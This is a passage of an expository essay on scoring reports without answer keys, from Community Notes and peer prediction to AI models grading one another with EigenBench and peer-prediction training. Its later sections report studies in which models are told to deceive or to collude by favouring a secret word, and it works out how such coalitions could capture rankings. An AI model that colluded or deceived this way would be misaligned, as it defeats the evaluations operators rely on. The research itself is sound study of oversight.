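Here *μ* is a general level that all ratings share, *i*ᵤ is the user's generosity and *i*ₙ is the note's general helpfulness. The last term, for viewpoint, is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The program infers the main line of disagreement from the ratings, without being told who is left-wing or right-wing, much as joint inference finds a hidden variable behind agreement. A note appears publicly if its *i*ₙ is high enough.

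Suppose *μ* is 0.5, everyone is equally generous, and each user's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Nine users at +1 rate a note helpful and one user at −1 rates it not helpful. Its average rating is 0.9, but a helpfulness of 0 and a slant of 0.5 fit every rating exactly. Four out of five users on each side rate a second note helpful, and the fifth rates it not helpful. Its average is 0.8, but its slant is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.3, so it ranks higher. If 90 more users at +1 rate the first note helpful, its average rises to 0.99 but its helpfulness stays at 0.

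If only one side has rated a note, the ratings can't show whether the note is helpful or merely slanted. The program penalises large values of the helpfulness and slant terms, with a heavier penalty on helpfulness. It therefore attributes high ratings from one side to viewpoint unless the other side also rates the note highly.

This should favour accurate notes because a "helpful" rating is stronger evidence when the note embarrasses the rater's side than when it suits it. Suppose users rate 80% of accurate notes and 60% of inaccurate ones helpful when the notes suit their side, but only 40% and 10% when the notes embarrass it. A "helpful" rating from the side a note suits then multiplies the odds that the note is accurate by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. One from the embarrassed side multiplies them by 0.4/0.1, or 4, so it is as strong evidence as about five from the other side. Political viewpoint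 also comes closer than reply length to meeting the condition in CARE's guarantee, because it pushes raters in opposite directions.

Raters may find a note helpful because it is short, polite and has a link, even if it is inaccurate. If a false belief is popular on both sides, a note that repeats it can get the same ratings as an accurate one. An attacker could also use fake accounts, some of them imitating the opposite side for a few weeks, to approve a note together. X relies on its own control of accounts to prevent this. Fact-checkers could measure the accuracy of published notes by checking the claims in a random sample, but they would also need to sample unpublished notes to find out what the rule excludes. An accurate note about a disputed election may never appear because one side won't accept it, and readers then see the false post with no correction.

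## Scoring reports by how well they predict other reports

A careful report takes effort, and someone who earns the same for any answer may not bother. If the operator can check answers later, proper scoring rules give contributors their highest expected payment when they report honestly. Peer prediction tries to create the same incentive when answers can't be checked, by treating another contributor's report as the outcome to be predicted.

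### Forecasting the next rating

The simplest scheme would pay people for agreeing with each other. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, explain why this fails and propose an alternative. In their numerical example, applied here to kettles, half of all models are good and half are poor, and 85% of buyers are satisfied with a good model but only 45% with a poor one. By Bayes' rule, a satisfied buyer should expect a 71% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, and a dissatisfied buyer should expect a 54% chance. If the operator paid for agreement, even a dissatisfied buyer would call the kettle good, because the next report is more likely to be favourable than not.

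In Miller and colleagues' method, buyers still report only "good" or "bad". The operator converts each report into a forecast of another buyer's report (a 71% or 54% chance of "good") and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, which is log loss with the sign reversed, a dissatisfied buyer who reports "bad" expects to score

0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69,

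and one who reports "good" expects

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75.

A buyer can expect to earn more by reporting honestly, because the operator then submits the forecast that the buyer believes. The operator can add a constant to the payments to make them positive, and can multiply them until the reward for an informed report makes up for the effort of trying the kettle.

This method requires little of buyers, but the operator must know the probabilities, and buyers must agree that they are right. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings and letting buyers with different beliefs state those beliefs before they try the product.

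The calculation also assumes that the other buyer is honest. Honest reporting is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, but it is not the only one. If everybody always reports "good", each buyer scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. A buyer who switches to "bad" while the others keep saying "good" scores ln 0.54 = −0.62. Always reporting "good" is therefore also an equilibrium, called an *uninformative equilibrium* because the reports carry no information about the kettles. According to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016), honesty is typically not the equilibrium with the highest payoff in the original method.

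To guard against collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison buyer at random after the reports are in. They also suggest having an outside expert investigate suspicious patterns, which is an external check. In another version they describe, buyers fund one another's payments, so the total is always zero. Buyers who agree on a false report then earn nothing extra as a group, but they still avoid having to test the kettle.

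### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, works without the operator knowing any probabilities. Each contributor gives an answer and also forecasts how everyone else will answer. The forecast earns more the closer it is to the actual split. The answer earns

ln(share of people who gave it ÷ share that people predicted),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of all the forecasts. Suppose 30% of students say they have cheated in an exam, but everyone had predicted 20%. Each "yes" then earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and each "no" earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13.

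Answers that are more common than people predicted therefore score well. This encourages honesty because people can treat their own case as evidence about others. A dissatisfied kettle buyer expects more dissatisfaction than satisfied buyers do, and so expects "bad" to be more common than buyers predict on average. With very many buyers and the same probabilities as before, a dissatisfied buyer expects an answer score of 0.15 for reporting "bad" and −0.19 for reporting "good".

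The operator no longer needs to know the probabilities, but contributors still need to share the same starting beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. A buyer who knows they are unusually fussy has little reason to think other people share their complaint. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) also notes that Prelec's version needs infinitely many contributors to guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium. Later versions need only three contributors.

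In the best-known test, psychologists answered an anonymous survey about questionable research practices. More of them admitted to such practices when the survey used the Bayesian truth serum. This probably reflects greater honesty, since few researchers would confess to something they hadn't done, but nobody knew the true rates.

### Subtracting the agreement between different items

A third approach uses each contributor's answers to many items. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed it for yes-or-no questions in 2013, and Shnayder and colleagues later extended it to questions with more possible answers. The multi-task score is

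(how often two raters agree on the same item) − (how often their answers to different items match).

The second term removes agreement that comes from habit. If both raters say yes to everything, their answers match as often on different items as on the same one, so they score zero.

Suppose two students grade essays as pass or fail, half of the essays deserve to pass, and each student independently judges 80% of them correctly. They agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of essays. Their verdicts on two different essays match half the time, so they earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. But the students could skip the reading and pass only the essays longer than five pages. If half the essays are that long, and length is unrelated to quality, they agree on every essay and earn more than honest graders.

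| What both students do | Same essay | Different essays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Pass every essay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss separate coins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pass the long essays | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Reporting a feature present in a share *q* of the essays earns 2*q*(1 − *q*). Even a feature found in only a tenth of them, such as a title in capital letters, earns 0.18, the same as honest grading but without the work. Even two students who each grade correctly 95% of the time earn only about 0.41, less than the 0.50 for reporting a feature present in half the essays.

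Both honest grading and grading by length are equilibria, because a student who departs from the method everyone else uses earns nothing.

Miller and colleagues had already described a related problem, in which an economist on a review panel may know what computer scientists will think of a proposal and report that instead of a personal opinion. They suggest asking for each discipline's view separately. This works when the operator can list the other things that reviewers notice. Making that list is hard for essays, where any visible feature could serve as a shortcut.

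### Adding spot checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown based their argument on shortcuts like this. In their model, a rater can make an effort to learn something useful about an item or see another feature without effort. For simplicity, they assume that everyone sees the same feature and that it is unrelated to quality. They consider schemes that work with any group of three or more raters and don't require the operator to know the probabilities in advance.

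They prove that no such scheme can guarantee that honest reporting is the highest-paying equilibrium. The operator sees only the reports, and reports based on a feature that takes no effort to observe could have the same statistical pattern as honest ones. Raters who used that feature would receive the same payments for less effort.

An operator who can check some items can avoid this problem. A teacher, for example, could grade a random sample of the essays and pay students for matching those grades. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two ways of paying for reports on the other essays, peer prediction and a fixed amount regardless of what the student reports. They ask how often the teacher must check under each.

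Suppose, for example, that the effort of reading an essay carefully is equivalent to losing 0.06 points for a student, and that the teacher's grades are always right. When the teacher checks an essay, the multi-task formula determines the student's reward, with the teacher as the other rater. Honest grading then earns an average of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points, and grading by length earns nothing.

If the pay for unchecked essays is fixed, honesty is worthwhile when the teacher checks more than 20% of the essays, because 0.3*p* must be more than 0.06, where *p* is the share checked.

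With peer prediction for unchecked essays, a group that grades by length earns 0.5(1 − *p*) per essay. An honest group earns

0.3*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*) − 0.06.

The honest group does better only if the teacher checks more than 61% of the essays. The teacher would have to check more than 70% to persuade a single student to leave a group that grades by length. The teacher could reduce both percentages by lowering the peer-prediction payments, but they fall to 20% only as those payments approach zero.

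In a paper subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove the general result that a fixed reward with spot checks never needs more checking than peer prediction with spot checks. Their proof covers every peer-prediction scheme of this type they knew of, under some conditions on the free feature and the scoring rules. The fixed reward with spot checks also gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty is then a student's best choice whatever the other students do. They report that a grading system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

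That verdict depends on a demanding standard, that honesty be the only equilibrium or the equilibrium with the highest reward. If students expect one another to be honest, peer prediction needs no checks in this example, because an honest student earns 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12 and a lone student who grades by length earns nothing. Students who never talk may also struggle to settle on the same shortcut. The comparison ignores the total size of the rewards, which is reasonable for marks or points but less so for money.

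De Alfaro and colleagues had independently proposed a scheme that takes less of the teacher's time. They arrange students in layers. The teacher checks the top layer's grades, and the scheme compares each lower layer's grades with those of the layer above. Students in the second layer know that those above them have a reason to be honest, so honesty is their best choice too, and the same holds for each layer below. This makes honesty the only equilibrium, even though the teacher checks only the top layer. But students must know which layer they are in, and if the top layer grades carelessly, the incentive weakens for everyone below.

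### What paid players did

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether real people find uninformative equilibria, using nearly 2,000 online workers in the United States. Players take the part of children visiting a randomly chosen house on Halloween. One type of house gives out 20% M&M's and 80% gummy bears, and the other gives out 70% M&M's and 30% gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet, and a clown pays the children according to what they all claim to have received. Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of one another's earlier claims.

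The experiment used four peer-prediction payment rules. The first two compared each player with one other player, and the last two with all three others.

| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all claim the same sweet | Games that settled on fixed claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for agreeing on M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46% | 5% at most |
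| Equal pay for agreeing on either sweet | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% | under 4% |
| Identical claims not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5% | none |
| Low pay for identical claims | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Under the first rule, players usually settled on M&M's, the claim that paid the most. Under the second, they favoured gummy bears, which were slightly more common, so honest claims at the start probably led the group to choose them. The last two rules prevented most of this coordination but didn't make the players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players chose which sweet to claim almost at random.

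A fifth group earned $0.90 a round whatever they claimed, and two thirds of them were honest in every round. *Trick or Treat* concludes that peer prediction may do harm when honesty is as easy as strategic behaviour.

That condition matters because players only had to repeat what they saw on the screen. A student with fixed pay and no spot checks could save an hour by not reading the essays. The fixed-pay players also played alone and saw no one else's claims, so the payment rule was not the only difference. Keeping the same players together also gave them time to learn from each other. *Trick or Treat* suggests that future work use new partners in every round, which would make coordination harder.

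### Forecasts that will not resolve soon

Forecasters face a similar problem when a question will not resolve for decades, or ever. For example, nobody can observe how many people would have died in a pandemic under a policy that the government did not adopt. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If that group tries hard to be accurate, the best way to predict its forecast is usually to work out the right answer.

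Scoring reports by how well they predict other reports also has low-effort equilibria. Forecasters asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century could all answer zero and receive the highest score for agreement. Karger and colleagues show that this stops being an equilibrium if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will work carefully on the question, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer. They therefore recommend recruiting people with strong track records.

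Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases and oil prices. They were randomly assigned to three groups. In one, prizes went to the forecasters who came closest to the actual outcomes. In another, prizes went to those who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people who had excelled in an earlier tournament. In the control group, a lottery decided the prizes. The table gives median errors in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so more negative figures are better.

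| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as outcome scoring on the main measure, which used only people's central forecasts. On the second measure, which also used their estimates of how high or low each figure might be, its improvement over the lottery was about two thirds as large as outcome scoring's, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.03).

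This is a good result for reciprocal scoring, but the conditions helped. The panel's members had proved their skill on questions with known answers, and they were competing for a prize based on the actual outcomes. No such prize is available for a question about the next century, so the panel would need some other reason to stay careful.

Karger and colleagues also tried the method on estimates that could not be checked directly. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters each estimated how 13 policies, or bundles of policies, would affect American Covid deaths. The teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. But this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news stories. Their forecasts of total deaths without new policies could be checked later. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000,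 but the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had already died that year by late September.

The estimated effects of the policies are harder to judge. The teams ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, and a later European study also found such restrictions relatively ineffective. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most in the United States.

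Forecasters can also have reasons to leave out what they know. To score well, someone who finds an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will find most things. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. This argument applies to information people can look up, but an unusual insight may not occur to anybody else. In a survey after the Covid tournament, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though on average they described the differences as small.

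*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2020 attempt to test peer prediction for long-term forecasting, in which every group of online workers had a higher average error than a random guesser. The result is weak evidence for or against the payment rules, because the participants apparently had no useful knowledge to report.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival. Even skilled forecasters have few comparable past cases to learn from, so their track records on ordinary questions may not carry over to these threats.

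### An incentive is not a measurement

A payment can encourage honesty without showing who is reliable. Fixed pay with spot checks is the clearest case. If the teacher checks a random 20% of essays, every student has a reason to grade carefully, but a student who graded only three essays has about an even chance of never being checked, which would leave the teacher with no evidence about that student's accuracy.

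Peer-prediction scores can also be misleading measures of reliability. In the kettle example, an honest satisfied buyer expects to score −0.60 and an honest dissatisfied one −0.69, although neither is more reliable. In the version where payments add up to zero, the operator subtracts another buyer's score from each buyer's own. This doesn't change the incentives, because buyers can't influence the amount subtracted from their own scores, but a careful buyer's net score may be low because the other buyer was careful too.

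*Collective Revelation*, a paper on combining expert opinions, lists encouraging honesty and adjusting for how well informed each expert is as separate goals. A scheme designed for the first goal may need changes to serve the second. For instance, Miller and colleagues suggest that an operator who uses scores to decide which reviewers to invite back may prefer the logarithmic rule, because in one of their models its scores vary less for the same effort.

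The multi-task score is more useful as a measurement, as long as the raters are honest and err independently. On balanced yes-or-no items, it averages half the product of the two raters' skills, where skill is again twice the accuracy minus one. With a partner who is right 80% of the time, a rater who is equally accurate scores 0.18 on average, and one who is right 60% of the time scores 0.06. About 60 shared items are needed for this difference to reach two standard errors, compared with about 20 control questions.

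So a careful grader can easily get a poor score by bad luck. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes connect this variability in scores to fairness and measure it in simulations based on three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX.

More comparisons reduce the noise, but they can't reveal a shortcut that the contributors share. The students who pass every long essay would appear error-free by this measure, like the two websites that republished one feed. Operators who use peer prediction to rate language models face the same risk if the models respond to the same superficial features.

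## AI systems rating one another

Nobody has an answer key for questions such as which AI model is kindest, so some researchers take their evidence from the models being tested. In some methods, the models judge one another's replies. In others, a model scores well if its answer helps predict the other models' answers.

### How EigenBench works

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by how well they fit a "constitution", a written list of criteria for a value such as kindness. A program picks a scenario, usually a question from the forum r/AskReddit, and asks two models to respond. A third model, the judge, reads the criteria, comments on each response separately, and then picks the better one or declares a tie. The responding models never see the criteria, and the judge isn't told which model wrote which response. The judge compares the responses in both orders, and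 if its choice changes with the order, the program records a tie.

The program then fits a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. It gives each model two lists of numbers, a *disposition* *v* that describes its responses and a *judge lens* *u* that describes what it rewards in others. Judge *i*'s liking for model *j* is

*s*ᵢⱼ = e^(*u*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ),

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Because a lens has several numbers, judges can disagree about what kindness is. When Claude 3.5 Haiku played 20 historical figures, the lenses ran from secular figures such as Feynman and Lenin to Pope Francis.

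Leaving ties aside, the share of trust that judge *i* gives to model *j* is

*T*ᵢⱼ = *s*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σₗ *s*ᵢₗ,

the probability that *i* would choose *j*'s response as the best of all. EigenTrust turns this table into scores, so a high-scoring model's verdicts count for more. There are no trusted starting members, and each model also gives some trust to itself.

Chang and colleagues say their weighting assumes that a model that fits the constitution better is also a better judge of whether others fit it. They think this is probably true of kindness, but note that plainspoken models may be no better than others at judging plainspokenness.

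On the kindness constitution, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of eight models with 1551 points, and Llama 4 Maverick ranked last with 1435. A model with an eighth of the trust would score 1500. The two scores correspond to 16.8% and 8.6% of the trust, so Gemini's verdicts counted about twice as much as Llama's.

The scores differ from the models' self-ratings. Grok 4 rated its own kindness 7 out of 7 but ranked sixth of the eight models, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating and ranked third. The method also detected deliberate changes to a small Llama model. The original scored lowest of six models on a constitution about being loving, and the two versions that developers had prompted or trained with that constitution scored highest.

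The choice of scenarios affects the rankings more than I expected. When prompts that volunteers had written for a chatbot replaced forum questions, GPT 4.1 fell from third of five models to last on kindness, and Grok 4 rose from fourth to second.

### Checking EigenBench against a key and against people

Chang and colleagues tested the method against known answers on GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They used 15 models with public GPQA scores. When two models chose different options, a third model judged which option was correct without access to the answer key.

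The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. It was 12 swaps of adjacent models away from the true ranking, a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.77. A random ranking would do this well about once in 200,000 tries.

EigenBench succeeded mostly by identifying weak models, and it placed the last four in exactly the right positions. It was less accurate at the top of the list, which usually matters most to someone choosing a model. Among the eight most accurate models, which answered 62% to 84% of questions correctly, it put nine of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. It ranked the true fourth-best model first and the true third-best eighth.

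A random ranking is also an easy baseline to beat. A harder one would rank models by how often they gave the most common answer, which requires no judging. The test also provides little evidence about the premise, because the models' shares of trust ranged only from 4.8% to 7.6%, close to the 6.7% that each of the 15 would have with an equal vote.

In the other check, seven people, some of whom helped write the paper, each compared responses to about 50 scenarios on the kindness criteria. Chang and colleagues converted each person's verdicts into shares of trust in the eight models, then measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences between their shares. The average distance was 0.3133 between people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. They conclude that models approximate human judgments about as closely as humans approximate each other.

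The first average is too low because its formula mistakenly includes the zero distance between each of the seven people and themselves, and so divides by 49 instead of 42. The corrected average is 0.3133 × 49/42 = 0.366, which means the models were closer to the people than the people were to one another.

A judge with no opinions could also be closer to people than they are to one another. If one person splits their trust between two models 60–40 and another splits it 40–60, the distance between them is 0.4. A judge who always splits it 50–50 is only 0.2 from each. Noise also makes people look further apart, because 50 scenarios give only a rough picture of a person's views, and a comparison between two people includes that error twice.

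### Models that favour a secret word

A developer could try to cheat by training its models to include a signal in their responses and to vote for any response that contains it. Hiding who wrote each response would not prevent this. Chang and colleagues tested the strategy by telling copies of one model to use the word "plebeian" and to prefer responses that contained it. They added up to five of these copies to a group of three ordinary models.

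The cheats' scores rose rapidly as their number grew. The three ordinary models' scores hardly changed, even when the cheats were in the majority, but Chang and colleagues had rescaled those three scores to keep their average fixed. The result therefore shows only that the ordinary models stayed in much the same position relative to one another, not that they stayed above the cheats.

The cheats also didn't always follow their instructions. Chang and colleagues expect that with a more forceful prompt they would dominate the ranking once they became a majority. In principle, a minority could be enough. Suppose two cheats compete with three honest models that see no difference in quality, and so give the pair 40% of their trust. If each cheat gives 90% of its trust to the pair, the pair's combined share *C* satisfies

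*C* = 0.9*C* + 0.4(1 − *C*),

which gives *C* = 0.8. Two models out of five would hold 80% of the trust.

EigenBench offers an optional defence of mixing in human verdicts as a fixed source of trust. If people supplied a fifth of the trust in this example and gave the cheats only 10% of that fifth, the cheats' share would fall to 57%. That is still well above 40%, so people would have to supply more of the trust, or the operator would have to find and remove the cheats.

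### Predicting another model's answer

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. In slides for a talk, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle: how many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is four, though three seems obvious. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say three, while someone who believes the answer is three has no reason to expect anyone to say four. So the ability to predict other people's answers can reveal who knows more, even to an observer who can't solve the puzzle.

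In the method itself, the models under test only answer the question. A separate model, often much smaller, makes the predictions. (Qiu and colleagues call it the expert, which is confusing for what may be the weakest model involved, so I will call it the predictor.) It sees three earlier questions with the answers that two of the models gave, followed by the new question. The program records the probability that the predictor assigns to one model's answer, first without seeing the other model's answer and then after seeing it. Model *s* earns

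Σₜ Σⱼ [ln *P*ⱼ(*A*ₜ | *A*ₛ) − ln *P*ⱼ(*A*ₜ)],

where *A*ₛ is its own answer, *A*ₜ is the answer of another model *t*, and *P*ⱼ is the probability given by predictor *j*. If seeing the answer of *s* raises the probability of another answer from 10% to 20%, *s* earns ln 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 5%, *s* loses the same amount.

Take a yes-or-no question on which two models are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree 68% of the time, and a predictor that knows this gives 68% to the answer it has just seen. An honest model then earns on average

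0.68 × ln(0.68/0.50) + 0.32 × ln(0.32/0.50) = 0.07.

A model that always reports the opposite of what it believes scores −0.21, because the predictor relies on its reports and so usually predicts the other model's answer incorrectly.

### Two theorems about shared beliefs

The first theorem assumes that all models and predictors start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is, though the operator doesn't need to know these beliefs. Under this assumption, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average score. This is because the average score equals the *mutual information* between two models' answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, and a model can't increase it by distorting its own answer.

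Other equilibria can still tie with honesty for the highest score. If every model reversed its answers and the predictor expected this, each would again score 0.07. The theorem also assumes that a model can report only its own answer or a distortion of it. This excludes cases like the students who grade essays by length, so the earlier proof that no such scheme can guarantee that honesty scores highest does not apply. But real models can also respond to length, tone and many other features.

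Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of identical beliefs unrealistic and relax it in a second theorem. Here the beliefs may differ, as long as they are independent draws from one population and don't differ too widely. With enough models and predictors, no model can expect to gain more than a small amount *ε* by being dishonest. The theorem requires at least

(16*B*/*ε*) × ln(*B*/*ε* + *K*/*δ*)

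of each, where *K* is the number of possible answers and *δ* is the probability that the guarantee fails. *B* combines limits on how much beliefs can differ and on how strongly two answers can be linked.

With *B* = 2, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 5%, the theorem's guarantee requires about 1,470 models and as many predictors for a question with four options. The paper also mentions free text of up to about 1,000 characters as a possible set of answers, for which the formula gives about 1.6 million. The main training experiment used four models and one predictor. Larger groups did better in the tests, as the theorem suggests they would, but its guarantee doesn't cover groups this small.

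### Deceptive models and weak predictors

For the experiments, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and general knowledge. All the questions had known answers, which the researchers used only to check the results.

Researchers first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. Training on an AI judge's grades recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The peer-prediction scores were based on answers from four copies of Llama, only one of which was instructed to deceive,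 so most answers were honest.

The second set of experiments tested whether scores could separate honest models from deceptive ones when the models were larger than the predictor or judge. AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction did better as the size gap widened, and still worked when the models were over 100 times the size of the predictor.

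Qiu and colleagues compare the predictor to a juror. A capable juror can work out the facts alone and gains little from a witness, but a weak one has to rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of harm.

The pattern is less smooth for individual models. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the deceptive version on 78.5% of questions. That share fell to 44.3%, below chance, with a 3-billion-parameter predictor and rose to 74.1% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

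Detecting deception is also different from detecting mistakes. In another test, Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's score on a question and whether its answer was correct.

| Parameters of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
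| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because answers are graded only as right or wrong. Still, the largest AI judge did better than peer prediction at any size, and with the two largest predictors, correct answers tended to score slightly lower than wrong ones. The juror comparison explains why a strong predictor would gain little from an honest answer, but not why the correlation became negative.

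An operator therefore needs to choose the predictor carefully. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible, but it means the operator again needs an answer key.

### When dishonest models are not a minority

Both theorems cover the case where one model lies and the others stay honest. Qiu and colleagues report only initial results on collusion. They told one, two or three of four Llama models to deceive. With a predictor of 7 billion parameters, one deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but two or three scored higher. With a predictor of 360 million parameters, the honest models still scored higher than two deceivers, and the results with three were mixed.

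To check whether the method just rewards answers that resemble the majority's, Qiu and colleagues tested it with three honest and three deceptive models from different developers. Small predictors again did better than large ones. But in all these tests, the deceivers were following the same kind of instruction separately. A real coalition could agree on one false answer and a shared way of defending it, which should make each member's answers much easier to predict from the others'.

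In the slides, Qiu and colleagues propose large and diverse groups as a defence against collusion, but call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution. They have the same reservation about private knowledge. A model that knows something no other model knows gains nothing by reporting it, just as a forecaster gains nothing from an article the comparison group hasn't read.

The number of judges that share an error also matters when models grade one another. In *CoEval*, by Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), a group of models writes the questions, answers them and scores the answers. The program gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel and to questions on which the models' scores differ most. Adding six judges that gave random scores to a panel of four did no harm, much as Ahn found with AGORA. But when five judges with the same systematic error were combined with four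 good ones, the program gave all the weight to the five and reversed the ranking.

Apartsin and Aperstein recommend using judges from different companies to make such a bloc unlikely. Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers and still made many of the same mistakes, so mixing companies may help less than Apartsin and Aperstein hope.

### Asking whether two answers share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask an AI judge a different question. Instead of choosing the better of two summaries, it decides whether they describe the same article. The score for two models is

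(share of same-article pairs it recognises) − (share of different-article pairs it wrongly accepts).

This is Youden's index applied to pairs of summaries, so a vague summary that would fit any article gets no credit. It resembles the multi-task score for essay graders, with a language model judging whether two summaries agree.

Robertson and Koyejo gave one model about 30 different instructions for each of ten tasks. They told it to be faithful to the source in some responses, and to distort the source or make little effort in others. They then measured how often a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one bad response, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was between 70% and 77% on nine translation and summarising tasks, and 54% on reviews of scientific papers. An AI judge of quality that could see the source did worse on nine of the ten tasks.

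Without the source, the quality judge could be badly wrong. On news articles, it preferred summaries with an invented conspiracy theory to their rivals 78% of the time, but preferred summaries written by people only 12% of the time. Summaries with invented content did much worse on the same-source score, but the human summaries (0.64) also scored below the faithful AI ones (0.70). Since most of the other summaries came from the same AI model, the score may partly reflect similarity to that model's style.

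Robertson and Koyejo state that their score measures information shared with peers, "not correctness". They also did not test the most obvious attack, in which a model packs its summary with every name and number in the article to increase its overlap with peers. Their theory covers models that distort what they know, whereas this model would add accurate but useless detail.

Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, shows in theory how to do without other models. The operator runs one model twice on the same task. If the two answers don't match, the payment is −1. If they do, the operator runs the model on new tasks until an answer happens to match the first one, and pays the number of new tasks minus one. For balanced yes-or-no questions, this takes two new tasks on average. A model that is right 80% of the time matches itself on 68% of questions if its errors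 are random, so it earns

0.68 × 1 − 0.32 = 0.36.

This is the square of its skill of 0.6, and the operator has used neither an answer key nor a second model. Comparing answers with one another usually understates how much they reveal about the task. In this example, the mutual information is 0.07 between two answers and 0.19 between one answer and the truth. Robertson's payments avoid this understatement.

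But the payments reward a model for responding differently to different tasks, whether or not the responses are right. If a model repeats a popular myth on every run, its answers match each other as well as correct ones would. Running the model again can average out random errors but not errors it makes every time.

The same problem affects methods that compare separate models. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) treats its models' reports as independent once the truth is fixed, on the grounds that the models run and process their inputs separately. That doesn't follow, because two models can learn the same mistake in training and repeat it without any contact.

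### From known answers to unknown ones

Chang and colleagues argue that the GPQA result supports using EigenBench for values, which have no answer key. I think the inference is weak. Models that can solve a physics question agree because they reach the right answer, while the other models' answers are spread over three wrong options. Questions about kindness may have no single right answer that would lead good judges to agree. Models could agree on them because their developers trained them to favor the same warm tone.

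CoEval reports that AI judges' scores had a correlation of 0.86 with correctness on science questions with definite answers, where the weighted panel's ranking of 13 models had a correlation of 0.95 with their true order. On open-ended summaries, the correlation with the reference scores was 0.23. An automatic comparison of texts produced those reference scores, and it is a rough measure of quality, so the panel may have done better than this suggests. The questions in the accuracy tests came from existing benchmarks. When the models wrote their own questions about drug interactions, the three judges ranked three models in the same order, but Apartsin and Aperstein had no answer key to check that ranking against.

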